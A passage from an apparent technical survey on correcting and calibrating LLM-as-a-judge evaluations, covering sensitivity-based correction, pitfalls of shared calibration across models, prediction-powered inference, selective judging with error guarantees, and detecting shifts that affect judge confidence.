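The formula accounts for chance but not for a change in the judge's behaviour, so after such a change, more data narrows the interval around a wrong estimate. In the example with the outdated sensitivity, 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labelled ones of each kind give a 95% interval of about 19 to 33%, which still contains the true 30%. With ten times as much data, the interval narrows to about 24 to 28% and excludes the true value.

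When the judge does behave the same way in both sets, the intervals contain the true value about as often as they should. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models answered better. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

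Estimating directly from the human labels can be better than using them to correct the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

The method allows the share of unsafe outputs to differ between the labelled set and the real evaluation, but not the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If these depend on a known factor such as length, Lee and colleagues recommend in their poster correcting short and long responses separately and averaging the results. The same approach would work for a cue that appears in some outputs, if someone has recorded which ones. If the judge itself changes, a new correction may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge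 Version Shift* recommends running the new judge on a fixed set of reference items first. If the new judge ranks the items differently, no formula can convert the old scores, and the old outputs need to be scored again.

### One calibration for two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that evaluation results can be badly wrong when evaluators measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's outputs and use them for every model because labels are expensive. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

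| Subject and judge | Truth | Raw verdicts | Shared calibration | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges made it look much worse. The shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The 95% intervals from shared calibration excluded zero in all four rows, so each comparison looked conclusive.

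The algebra explains why. When two models share one sensitivity and one specificity, the specificity terms cancel out:

$$\hat\theta_X - \hat\theta_Y = \frac{r_X - r_Y}{J}, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a $J$ between 0 and 1 enlarges the difference between the models but never changes its sign. If the wrong model ranks first on the raw verdicts, correcting both models with the same calibration will keep it first and widen its lead.

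The raw verdicts were wrong in biology because the judges could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. For Gemma's answers, $J$ was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. This check would have revealed the problem in biology but not the one in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero. Calibrating separately for each model avoids a confident wrong answer, but the interval for biology with Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points.

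A judge that favours one model's style, as in the earlier example of models X and Y, causes the same problem, even if people calibrated it carefully on the other model's outputs.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, the method in the table's last column, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose people label a random 200 of 10,000 outputs and find that 28% are unsafe. The judge, using the biasing prompt throughout, labels 29% of those 200 UNSAFE and 31% of all 10,000. The sample therefore probably contains too few unsafe outputs, and the method raises the human figure:

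$$\hat\theta = 28\% + \lambda\,(31\% - 29\%)$$

In the basic version, $\lambda$ is 1, which gives an estimate of 30%. A refinement called PPI++, which Fiedler uses, sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here that value is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 29.4%. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

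The biasing prompt does little harm because it affects both of the judge's rates. It only makes the verdicts less informative. In this example, 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are about as useful as 380 labels alone. If the judge had not been given the biasing prompt, they would be as useful as nearly 500.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of those under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased when the share of correct answers differs between the two sets, whereas the sensitivity formula still works. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when a cue may have changed the judge, and the sensitivity formula is better when the judge has stayed the same but the mix of outputs has changed. Neither method corrects adequately for a very weak judge. In biology, prediction-powered inference ranked the right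 model first but overstated its lead by about 9 or 10 points.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

Correcting a rate does not show which verdicts are wrong. Selective judging addresses this by accepting only verdicts above a confidence threshold and limiting the error rate among them. The user chooses a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails:

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{error rate among accepted verdicts} \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

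The probability refers to the random choice of the labelled items used to set the threshold. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. Each time, they count the errors among the labelled verdicts it would accept and compute an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%. If 12 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the limit is about 9% and the threshold can go lower. If 26 of 300 are wrong, the limit is about 11%, so the procedure stops and keeps the previous threshold.

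The system also saves money by asking a cheap judge first and passing its doubtful cases to stronger ones. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people, it judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. It used GPT-4 for less than a fifth of the verdicts it accepted. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of 0.85 or more covered 95% of the comparisons but met the target in only 0.1% of the splits.

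*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the idea to factual questions. If the judge's uncertainty is too high, it searches the web and judges again. If the uncertainty is still too high, it gives no verdict. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a maximum error rate of 20%, searching raised the share of accepted verdicts from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

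However, the proof does not fully cover the 74%, because it applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, and the team searched many pairs for the one that accepted the most verdicts. A strict correction for this search lowers the share to 30%, which the proof does cover. The correction is probably too cautious, since the error rates in the experiments stayed below the target without it.

Both guarantees assume that the labelled items and the new ones are independent draws from the same source and that the judge handles both the same way. They also limit only the average error. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that in question answering, after a moderate change in the mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the error limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials.

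A poor confidence signal reduces the number of accepted verdicts but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Badshah and colleagues use token probabilities and leave judges without them to future work, but the mathematics requires only one score per item, obtained the same way each time. That score could be the share of ten repeated verdicts that agree.

### When a cue changes the confidence signal

A cue that appears after calibration breaks the assumption that the judge handles old and new items alike. Suppose the company in the earlier example had a guarantee of at most 7% errors among accepted verdicts. Either of the two cues would break that guarantee without changing any verdict, since the error rate would be 8.3% with one and 10% with the other. The threshold would still be 0.80, but a confidence of 0.80 would no longer correspond to the same chance of error.

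Salem and colleagues, who also tested a changed prompt, report that recalibrating can restore the guarantee after such a change.

Some changes do little damage. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds using answers from one group of models, tested them on answers from another, and still met the target in more than 90% of the splits. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, most of the top results had changed, but the error rates stayed below the limit. These tests are encouraging, but neither added a cue designed to influence the judge.

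Typed decision models have the same weakness. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (*SHIFT-JEV*, 2026) set thresholds for a 10% error limit and tested them on data that differed from the calibration data. The error rate exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests when the thresholds were on the model's highest probability, and in 3 to 5 when they were on a score that combined several warning signs. The second result is close to the three or so failures that the method would allow even without a shift. The team states that no guarantee is possible for unanticipated shifts.

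A researcher who knows the cue in advance can sometimes remove its effect from the signal. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities before computing the judge's confidence, so a preference for one position largely cancels out.

Unknown cues require monitoring. Confidence-based alarms missed some changes in how often each option was correct, and Saeed and colleagues detected 95 to 99% of these missed changes by comparing each decision's share with its usual value. This check needs only verdicts, but it cannot detect a cue that changes confidence without flipping verdicts, because the shares stay the same.

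People can detect a rise in the error rate, whatever its cause, by checking a random sample of the accepted verdicts. They would need to check about 310 verdicts to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 8.3%.
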